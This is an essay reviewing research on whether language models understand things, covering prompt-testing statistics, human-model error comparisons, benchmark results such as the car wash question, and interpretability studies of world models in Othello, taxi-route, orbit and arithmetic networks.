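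Gwern also borrows Alexander's joking term "lizardman constant" for the few percent of people who will agree to anything in a survey, such as the 4 percent or so who may say that lizard people rule the earth. We would ask these people more questions before concluding that they understand nothing, and Gwern thinks GPT-3's critics should do the same with GPT-3. Gwern adds that Marcus and Davis had screened their prompts on the game AI Dungeon, which always used the older GPT-2 for its first response to stop people from getting free access to GPT-3. Some of the errors they saw during screening may therefore have been GPT-2's.

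The rule's first half depends on how easy the right answer is to guess. If a question has *k* equally tempting answers, a program that guesses will be right at least once in *n* tries with probability

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

| Equally tempting answers | Chance of at least one right answer in ten guesses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

One right answer in ten on a two-way choice is therefore no sign of knowledge. A program that got exactly one right would be doing worse than chance, and would probably have a systematic preference for the wrong answer. On an open question with a thousand plausible answers, one success in ten would be quite good evidence of knowledge. Marcus's question about the trophies is worded as an open question, but a program that has learned only that the answer is a small number has perhaps ten to choose from. By guessing among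 them at random, it would get the total right at least once in ten tries about two-thirds of the time.

More tries weaken the evidence further. If each guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 10 percent with 100 guesses and 63 percent with 1,000.

The second half of the rule is true only if "prove" means prove beyond any doubt. Suppose a model that knows something would show it on 30 percent of reasonable prompts. Its chance of failing 20 such prompts in a row would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so 20 failures would be strong evidence that it doesn't know. This assumes the prompts are independent, which they might not be. If tokens hide the relevant letters, as in "strawberry", every rewording may fail for the same reason. The tester should therefore vary the format and the type of question as well as the wording.

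### When to stop making excuses

Someone determined to defend a model can respond to any failure by asking for another prompt. Dentella and colleagues warned that if any test that works for people can be rejected as unsuitable for machines, nobody could refute the claim that machines have humanlike language. Defenders also tend to question the test only when a model fails. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out, a model can pass a test by using a shallow shortcut, just as it can fail one for an irrelevant reason, so anyone who investigates the failures should investigate the successes too.

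Researchers can limit their own freedom by fixing the prompts, the number of tries and the marking in advance. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, registered their study publicly before running it. They tested ChatGPT on 148 types of sentence in three formats and compared its judgements with those of linguists and laypeople. Because they had planned all three formats from the start, they could not simply pick the one that made ChatGPT look best or worst.

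Researchers who search for a better prompt should choose it on one set of questions and score it on another. Suppose a program answers ten yes-or-no questions by guessing at random, and guesses again each time the tester rewords the instructions. After 1,000 rewordings, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one has produced a perfect score. But that wording has only one chance in 1,024 of getting ten new questions right. Researchers should also try the same wording on a program known to lack the ability. If that program improves as well, the prompt probably reveals the answers.

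Anyone who excuses a failure should also predict what would make it go away. In one dispute, models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" but got worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues blamed the counting needed to find a letter's place in the new alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf accept a demand of the test as an excuse only if it lowers the score and is separate from the ability being tested. Counting seems separate from analogy, but it must also have caused the failures. If it did, the models should recover when given a tool that counts for them. If they still fail, their defenders should drop that excuse.

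Sometimes the way a machine was tested can't explain its failure. Firestone describes experiments in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another or whether two shapes touched, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Kim and colleagues had ruled out an inability to make out the shapes as the cause. A restrictive list of labels could not explain the failure either, because the networks had only two answers to choose from.

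## How far models' errors resemble people's

A person and a model can get the same score on a fair test and still miss different questions. Alexander published only the total scores for his five-year-old and GPT-3, so nobody can tell whether the two missed the same questions.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2020, when they were comparing people with image-recognition networks. They called it error consistency. It starts from how often two subjects agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong about an item, and corrects for the agreement that luck would produce. If one subject is right a fraction *p* of the time and the other a fraction *q*, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a fraction

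c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the items. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

which is 0 if they agree no more than chance and 1 if they miss exactly the same items. Two subjects who are each 80 percent accurate would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent. If they actually agree on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In a test of 100 questions, each of them would have missed 20, and they would have 12 of those misses in common, where luck would give them four.

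Alexander's totals, 73 percent for the child and 63 percent for GPT-3, are consistent with a wide range of κ values. κ would be about 0.77 if GPT-3 missed every question the child missed and a few more, and about −0.45 if the two missed no questions in common.

The measure can make unlike subjects look alike, because some questions are hard for almost everyone. Two subjects also count as agreeing if both give the wrong location for the keys, even if one says a purse and the other says the bottom of the ocean. Geirhos and colleagues found that their networks shared many errors with one another, but shared hardly more errors with people than expected by chance.

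### Believable conclusions

The best evidence that language models' errors resemble people's comes from logic puzzles. People often accept the following argument because they already believe its conclusion: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form which concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect.

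Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new puzzles of this kind to reduce the chance that the puzzles were in the models' training data. They gave them to five language models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and to 985 people in the UK. People and all five models judged the arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. People and models also tended to misjudge the same arguments, even among arguments that matched in validity and believability. The models were less confident about the arguments that people took longer to judge.

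The effect nearly vanished on easier puzzles. To complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", people and models usually chose "seas are smaller than puddles", even though it is absurd.

The resemblance was weaker on a card problem by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the task is to choose the cards you must turn over to check it. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3, the two the rule mentions. They do much better when the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21.

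In the new experiment, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models also did better on realistic rules, and generally outperformed people. But the models made different mistakes, choosing the two mentioned cards less often than people did and more often picking a card like the F, which the rule doesn't cover. This difference is uncertain, because another way of scoring the models' answers sometimes brought their errors closer to people's.

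These results support the parity argument with proper data. Critics had inferred from models' dependence on familiar content that they weren't really reasoning, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that most people would fail the same standard. The results don't show where the resemblance comes from, though. Models may have picked up people's bad habits from people's writing, or people and models may both have learned, sensibly, that believable conclusions are usually right. Only the second explanation would support Alexander's later claim that people and machines err for the same reason.

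### Trick questions

Older models also fell for questions written to trip people up. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, put together 200 of them, all new variations on well-known puzzles. Some were about prices, like Hu and Frank's puzzle about the chair and the coat. Another was where whales have their gills, and GPT-3 placed them on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes.

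On the 150 puzzles involving numbers, GPT-3 gave the tempting answer 87 percent of the time, the right answer 5 percent and another wrong answer 8 percent. It usually had the knowledge it needed. When the researchers asked separately for the facts behind the false assumptions, such as the one about gills, GPT-3 got every one right. It also solved all the price puzzles when they removed the phrase "more than". People similarly answer the Moses question wrongly although they know about Noah.

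The resemblance was temporary. GPT-1, GPT-2 and other early models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. GPT-3 mostly gave tempting wrong answers and got 10.5 percent of the 200 questions right. ChatGPT got 79.5 percent right, and GPT-4 got 97 percent. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), the published version of the study, adds that the newer models stayed accurate even when they could not write out their reasoning first. So a humanlike error may be evidence that a model has improved on its predecessors or that it lags behind newer models, depending on the model.

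Other tests of the same generation found much less resemblance. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the wrong answers did not match the bias the puzzle was meant to provoke. GPT-3.5 showed humanlike biases most often, in 21.7 percent of its responses. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports mixed results for later systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). They beat a human control group on a Wason-type reasoning task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian, but they still made some of the usual human misjudgements about how common certain words are.

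The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. A trick question has one wrong answer that attracts people, and psychologists keep the questions that many people get wrong. A test made of such questions can show that a machine shares a human weakness, but it is unlikely to reveal weaknesses that people don't have.

### Common and uncommon answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for weaknesses that people would not think to test for. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

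"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Decoding a message means moving every letter back 13 places, which is no harder for a strange sentence than for an ordinary one. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97 percent of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it wasn't. It was also better at counting 30 letters than 29, apparently because people write the number 30 more often.

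A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model decodes the letters imperfectly and settles on an answer by combining two things:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer)

One of the messages ended in "a bridge of their owl", where "own" is an easy mistake for "owl". If the letters make "owl" ten times more likely than "own", but "own" is a thousand times more common in that position, then "own" is a hundred times more likely overall. A program that shifted each letter exactly would never make this mistake, because the cipher would rule out "own" however common it was. The errors are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 was not carrying out the procedure exactly.

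McCoy and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, but they suspect that people have the same tendency to a lesser degree. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often take it to mean that the daughter got the candle, replacing an unlikely message with a likelier one. But someone decoding letter by letter with a pencil should be about equally accurate on odd and ordinary sentences. People also tend to know when they are struggling. After GPT-4 had failed fifteen of these tasks, the researchers asked it to rate how difficult each had been on a scale from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

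The effect was smaller in o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that o1 decoded 92 percent of the most likely messages and 47 percent of the least likely. Earlier models did much worse on rare versions of a task, such as sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, than on common ones, but o1 did about equally well on both. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*. Since o1 dates from 2024, its scores don't show how current models perform. But the researchers predicted the effect from the way models learn before they tested for it, which makes it better evidence of a real difference from people than a collection of odd mistakes would be.

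### Correct definitions and failed examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such differences undermine the exams on which models do well. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but we trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

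In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each possible example as valid or not, and *f\** is the correct one. Let *H* be the set of all the interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if

f ∈ H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f\*

and no smaller set would do. In other words, the only human interpretation that gets all of *S* right is the correct one. But a machine's interpretation might not be in *H* at all. Then the machine could answer every question in *S* correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly all façade. They conclude that tests made for people are valid for machines if machines misunderstand things in the same ways as people. Strictly, the machines' misunderstandings could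 differ from ours, as long as none of them would pass the test.

The experiment treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding, on the assumption that a person who can define a haiku understands haikus. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 percent of their definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time both when writing their own examples and when editing existing ones. When they had to recognise examples, they got about 28 percent of the questions wrong, which the study reports as 55 percent because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 100. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, acknowledged that it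 didn't.

Other results suggest that the models often had no settled interpretation of a concept, even a wrong one. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time, but it did no better than average on a different, automated test of whether models agree with their own answers.

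The weak point of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is its assumption that no one who understood a concept would make the errors it gives as examples. They report no human scores. Plenty of students can recite a definition but not apply it, as Robin Hanson found when marking economics essays. The researchers concede that they wouldn't trust a student's grasp of the quadratic formula without seeing the student use it a few times, so they tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. The models still often failed later questions. To show that people differ from models in this, someone would have to give the same questions to people who had passed the same keystone.

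If the argument is right, it also weakens Marcus's case. His questions seem revealing because a person who lost count of three trophies would have something badly wrong with them. But if machines go wrong in ways that people don't, such a mistake is no better evidence about a machine's understanding than a good exam result is.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a new question spread on social media, asking whether someone who needs to wash their car should walk or drive to the nearest car wash, 50 metres away. The chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

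Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question ten times, allowing only "walk" or "drive" as answers. Five models chose "drive" every time and 33 never did. Models that chose "walk" typically said that the distance was short and walking saved fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. One model, Sonar, got the right answer on its first run by arguing that driving was greener because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded "walk".

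Unusually, this test has a human baseline. A survey company gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Wunderlich, whose company sells access to language models, had expected far more people to choose "drive".

Some of the other 28.5 percent may have made the models' mistake of attending only to the distance, and some may not have read the question, but their answers don't show which. They had only two buttons to choose from and no reason to take care. The result would have been the same if 57 percent of the people had pressed a button at random and everyone else had known the answer.

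In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a better way to use such questions. A model might choose "drive" because the car has to be there, or because driving is usually the safe choice. To tell these reasons apart, they wrote pairs of questions that differed by a few words at most. For example, someone collecting a couch should drive, but someone collecting a lamp can walk. Five raters judged each question, and the test used 100 pairs on which they largely agreed. The researchers fixed the questions before giving them to any model, then tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. The table shows results for four of the models, with the raters for comparison.

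| | Respects the requirement when there is one | Acts as if there were one when there isn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A subject who ignored the requirement, or who always drove, would have a difference of 0. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as the raters. The raters' score is inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which the raters agreed. The raters were also trained and paid, which may be why they did so much better than the crowd with the two buttons. Both people and models were more likely to imagine a requirement than to overlook one.

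Most models had particular trouble with questions in which an object had to be at the destination, such as the car wash question. They met this requirement 73 percent of the time on average, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46 percent of the time on average. But two of the ten models were nearly perfect on every kind of question.

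Li and colleagues also varied the distance. For seven open models they calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, *s* for the car wash should be negative at every distance. In fact it fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop, only lower. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They seem to have switched because the car wash was far away, with the need to bring the car as one more consideration on the side of driving. Nobody has run the same experiment on people, and it would be worth doing. If the 28.5 percent who chose "walk" at 50 metres shrank steadily as the distance grew,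 people would show a similar curve.

A model's accuracy also depends heavily on the text around the question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car wash question right in all of 100 trials when the question came with a short set of instructions for reasoning about the task. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

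The original question is now a poor test because it is famous. Opper, the company behind the first test, later gave six models a reworded version, and all six chose to take the car. One mentioned the "AI car wash test". GPT-5.4 gave the right reason but added that walking might make sense at a self-service wash "where you did not need the vehicle".

### Questions chosen because models fail them

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report the lowest recent scores. They wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. They surrounded the impossible part with quantities and prices that could prompt a model to calculate. A model got credit only if it pointed out the problem and refused. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 54.8 percent of the requests, GPT-5.5 for 45.5 percent,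 and eight of the twelve models for less than 30 percent.

These figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues report that they tried each request on a strong model, reworded the ones it handled well, and kept versions it failed. They also tested no people, and a tired person might well make the same mistake and start working out how many trips with the spoon it would take.

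They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but the details of the task suppress it. As evidence, they took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway, and asked again without the distracting task. More than 90 percent of the new answers were right. But in those cases the models had already shown that they knew about the problem. The experiment didn't cover the cases where a model never mentioned it, which look most like ignorance.

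A short instruction to check whether the task was possible raised the scores considerably. But every request in the collection was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Li and colleagues found that such gains can be illusory. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first improved its results on their larger, looser collection of questions, but on the matched pairs it only led the model to add more requirements that didn't exist.

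### Olympiad medals and silly mistakes

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing mathematical problems. Yet in July 2026 the models that Li and colleagues tested still chose, on average, to walk to the tyre shop more often than to drive.

People call this combination of expert work and elementary failure jaggedness. The Yale Review contrasts it with human ability, where skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. One of its examples is a sum about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever their size, but adding remarks like this made several models do much worse. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes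 tasks that are merely tedious, such as counting how often a word occurs in a long paragraph. Models did worse as the paragraphs got longer, but people presumably do too, so this is a weaker example.

"Easy" here means easy for people. Our own abilities are jagged compared with a calculator's, since we can recognise a face instantly but struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. So jaggedness shows that models are unlike us, but not that they understand nothing. It does make both men's accounts of understanding look too simple. Alexander compares models to five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and teenagers, but no age fits a system that can win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and may be less reliable than an adult about tyres. Marcus thinks such a system lacks something basic, yet it can solve problems that defeat most adults, although Olympiad problems require little knowledge of everyday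 things such as cars.

In 2022, Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten a 66 percent chance that a model with "few or no embarrassing errors" of practical reasoning would exist before 2030. He suggested testing the model against a ten-year-old.

Nobody seems to have given ten-year-olds and current models the same questions. But DeepSeek V4 Pro matched trained adults on Li and colleagues' pairs, so it would very probably beat a child. The main wording is harder to judge because it depends on who chooses the questions. Anyone who searches for failures, as Wu and colleagues did and as Marcus offered to do with GPT-4, will find embarrassing ones in every model tested so far, and would probably find some in every adult too. The best models of July 2026 hardly ever overlooked a requirement on questions that weren't selected to defeat models. Their remaining mistakes were mostly excessive caution,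 such as driving to fetch a lamp, which is wasteful but not very embarrassing.

The forecast has probably already come true by the test Alexander suggested, more than three years early. It hasn't yet come true on a strict reading of "few or no embarrassing errors", but only one model has to meet that standard. The labs have released stronger models since July, and 66 percent now looks too low.

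## Checking for world models directly

Wrong answers are only indirect evidence about what a model represents. Researchers can also record the numbers inside a neural network while it works, and change them to see what happens. They have done this mostly with small networks trained on games, taxi routes or planetary orbits, because in these domains they know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

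### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change squares all over the board, and a list of moves does not record these changes.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small GPT-style network trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It was never given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that the network had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began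 with one particular opening move out of the four possible. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by using a probe, a second, much smaller network. The probe is trained to predict from the first network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its answer) whether each square is black, white or empty. It got as few as 1.7 percent of the squares wrong. A probe might compute some of the board itself from traces of the moves in the activations, so the researchers also trained one on an Othello network with random parameters. That probe got about 26 percent wrong, so most of the information must have come from the Othello network's training.

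A simpler linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the form was simple. The earlier probe had been trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, while the network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe may therefore fail because researchers are looking for the wrong thing.

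A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network used the board state, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, for instance from white to black. The network's predictions changed to the legal moves for the altered board. If it chose its moves in some other way, its predictions should have stayed the same or turned to nonsense. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors by the rules for the altered board, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged.

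The alteration worked just as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The network could not have learned what to do on those boards from examples of them, so this is strong evidence that it computed its moves from a representation of the board.

How well a network learns the board depends on its training games. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, retested this network alongside one of the same design trained on about 110,000 championship games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should allow the same continuations after each sequence. The network trained on random games did well on this test, but the one trained on championship games did badly. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the first kept playing almost perfectly, while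 the other failed at once. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi trips in Manhattan. They took the start and end points from real rides and generated the routes themselves, writing each one as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random wandering. None of them saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

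On new trips, 96 to 99 percent of the networks' routes were valid, meaning they followed real streets to the destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. All three networks almost always chose a legal next turn.

Legal next moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4, the game of dropping discs into columns, with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program with no information about the board could pick columns at random and still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

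They therefore applied the test they had used for Othello, checking whether each network allowed the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. They also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions, using real streets wherever the directions allowed. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from those looked much more like Manhattan.

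Then they forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on varied shortest routes | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

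The drop from 99 to 66 percent understates how badly the model handled detours. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 68 percent (0.99³⁸) of such routes would have no detour. A score of 66 percent therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin the route, even though a driver who knew the streets could simply go round the block.

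### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network, whose tangled map is the best known. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. Many people had taken the tangled map as proof that near-perfect answers can hide a hopeless model of the world, but they were wrong about this network.

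They also showed that the network used the map. In one experiment they replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the false position. It never did so without the change, and only did so in 8 percent of trials when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection. They also found a separate "compass" that represented the direction of the destination. When they set it to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the network still chose legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

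The illegal turns happened because the network lost track of the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, which is called superposition. If the pattern for the true position is weak, an overlapping pattern can become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. This happened mostly when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 percent of positions in the training routes met both conditions, compared with 5.4 percent in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

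This also explains why the check with random errors was misleading. It ruled out mistakes scattered evenly over the routes, but the network's mistakes were concentrated in long rides that were still far from their destination. The random-walk network is like a tired speaker who knows the grammar but slips in a long sentence. Losing its place may not be its only problem, though, because even with the pattern strengthened, it failed 28 percent of rides in a severe detour test that forced up to three-quarters of the turns.

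The original conclusion about the network trained on shortest routes has held up. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position reliably at only 12.7 percent of intersections, and editing the activations to change that position usually failed to change the next turn correctly. A different probe, used earlier by Vafa and colleagues, identified the current intersection 91 percent of the time, so the network did represent its position to some extent. But that doesn't show it had a map of the streets, and its errors on detours suggest it had no good one. This is the clearest case in which rare errors revealed that a network with mostly correct answers had a poor world model.

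Design and training also matter. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues found that networks with more layers did much better on the taxi task. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. A network trained this way had the best representation of the streets of any that Beckmann and colleagues tested.

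### Orbits

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be next year. Newton's law also covers cases with no ellipse to continue, such as a rocket that fires its engine.

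Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of these a network learns. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they gave it a little further training in a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly, even in our own solar system.

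They also searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. For one sample of solar systems, they got a nonsensical formula in which force varies with cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), and each of the other four samples gave a different formula. The task was feasible, because a simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models that had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law. Each was given a planet's positions and ten of the forces and had to predict the rest, and most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so the models first had to infer that the numbers were about gravity. A person who didn't think of gravity would also have done badly. The result shows that the models failed to apply the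 law without a hint, but it is little evidence about whether they could apply it when asked.

A network that fails to learn Newton's law can still have learned something about orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

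Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. For short time steps, Newton's law needs only two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here *r* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The last two positions give the planet's speed and direction, and the force determines how they will change. A network that saw only two positions represented the force almost perfectly. One that saw 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. It also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to small errors.

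So a network can have a Keplerian model instead of a Newtonian one, and a test for Newton's law alone will not detect it. But the evidence for both models comes only from probes. Liu and colleagues did not change the represented force or ellipse to see whether the network's predictions changed too. They also gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received as input. That makes the force easier to find than in the original study.

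Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello, and found that networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. They took this as a sign that the networks had learned just enough of the board to choose legal moves. But their results also showed that training on Othello games helped with new questions about the board. A GPT-style network learned to judge which colour had more discs with 96 percent accuracy if it had first trained on games, and 75 percent if it had not. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. That network also had an accurate map, and the grouping was useful because confusing two such intersections did not lead to an illegal turn.

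### How Claude adds

Unlike the networks for Othello, taxis and orbits, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model trained on ordinary text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that the model runs side by side when it adds 36 and 59. One estimates the answer, at about 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

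If the estimate had been 89, the same method would have given 85. That answer is wrong by exactly ten, like GPT-3's answers with a missing carry, even though the method doesn't involve carrying.

The part that handles a 6 and a 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. It helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the part for two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore applies general arithmetic to very different texts rather than repeating sums it has seen. It is harder to say whether to call this understanding or pattern matching. The model relies on a memorised table for single digits, as most people do.

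When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions but had to learn to add on its own. Its training did not require its description to match its method.

People without brain damage also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position could have mattered. They gave the usual kind of reason for choosing stockings, just as Claude gave the usual method for adding. Such a report shows that the speaker lacks access to the process. Claude's report isn't evidence that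 it fails to understand addition, especially as the method it described is correct.

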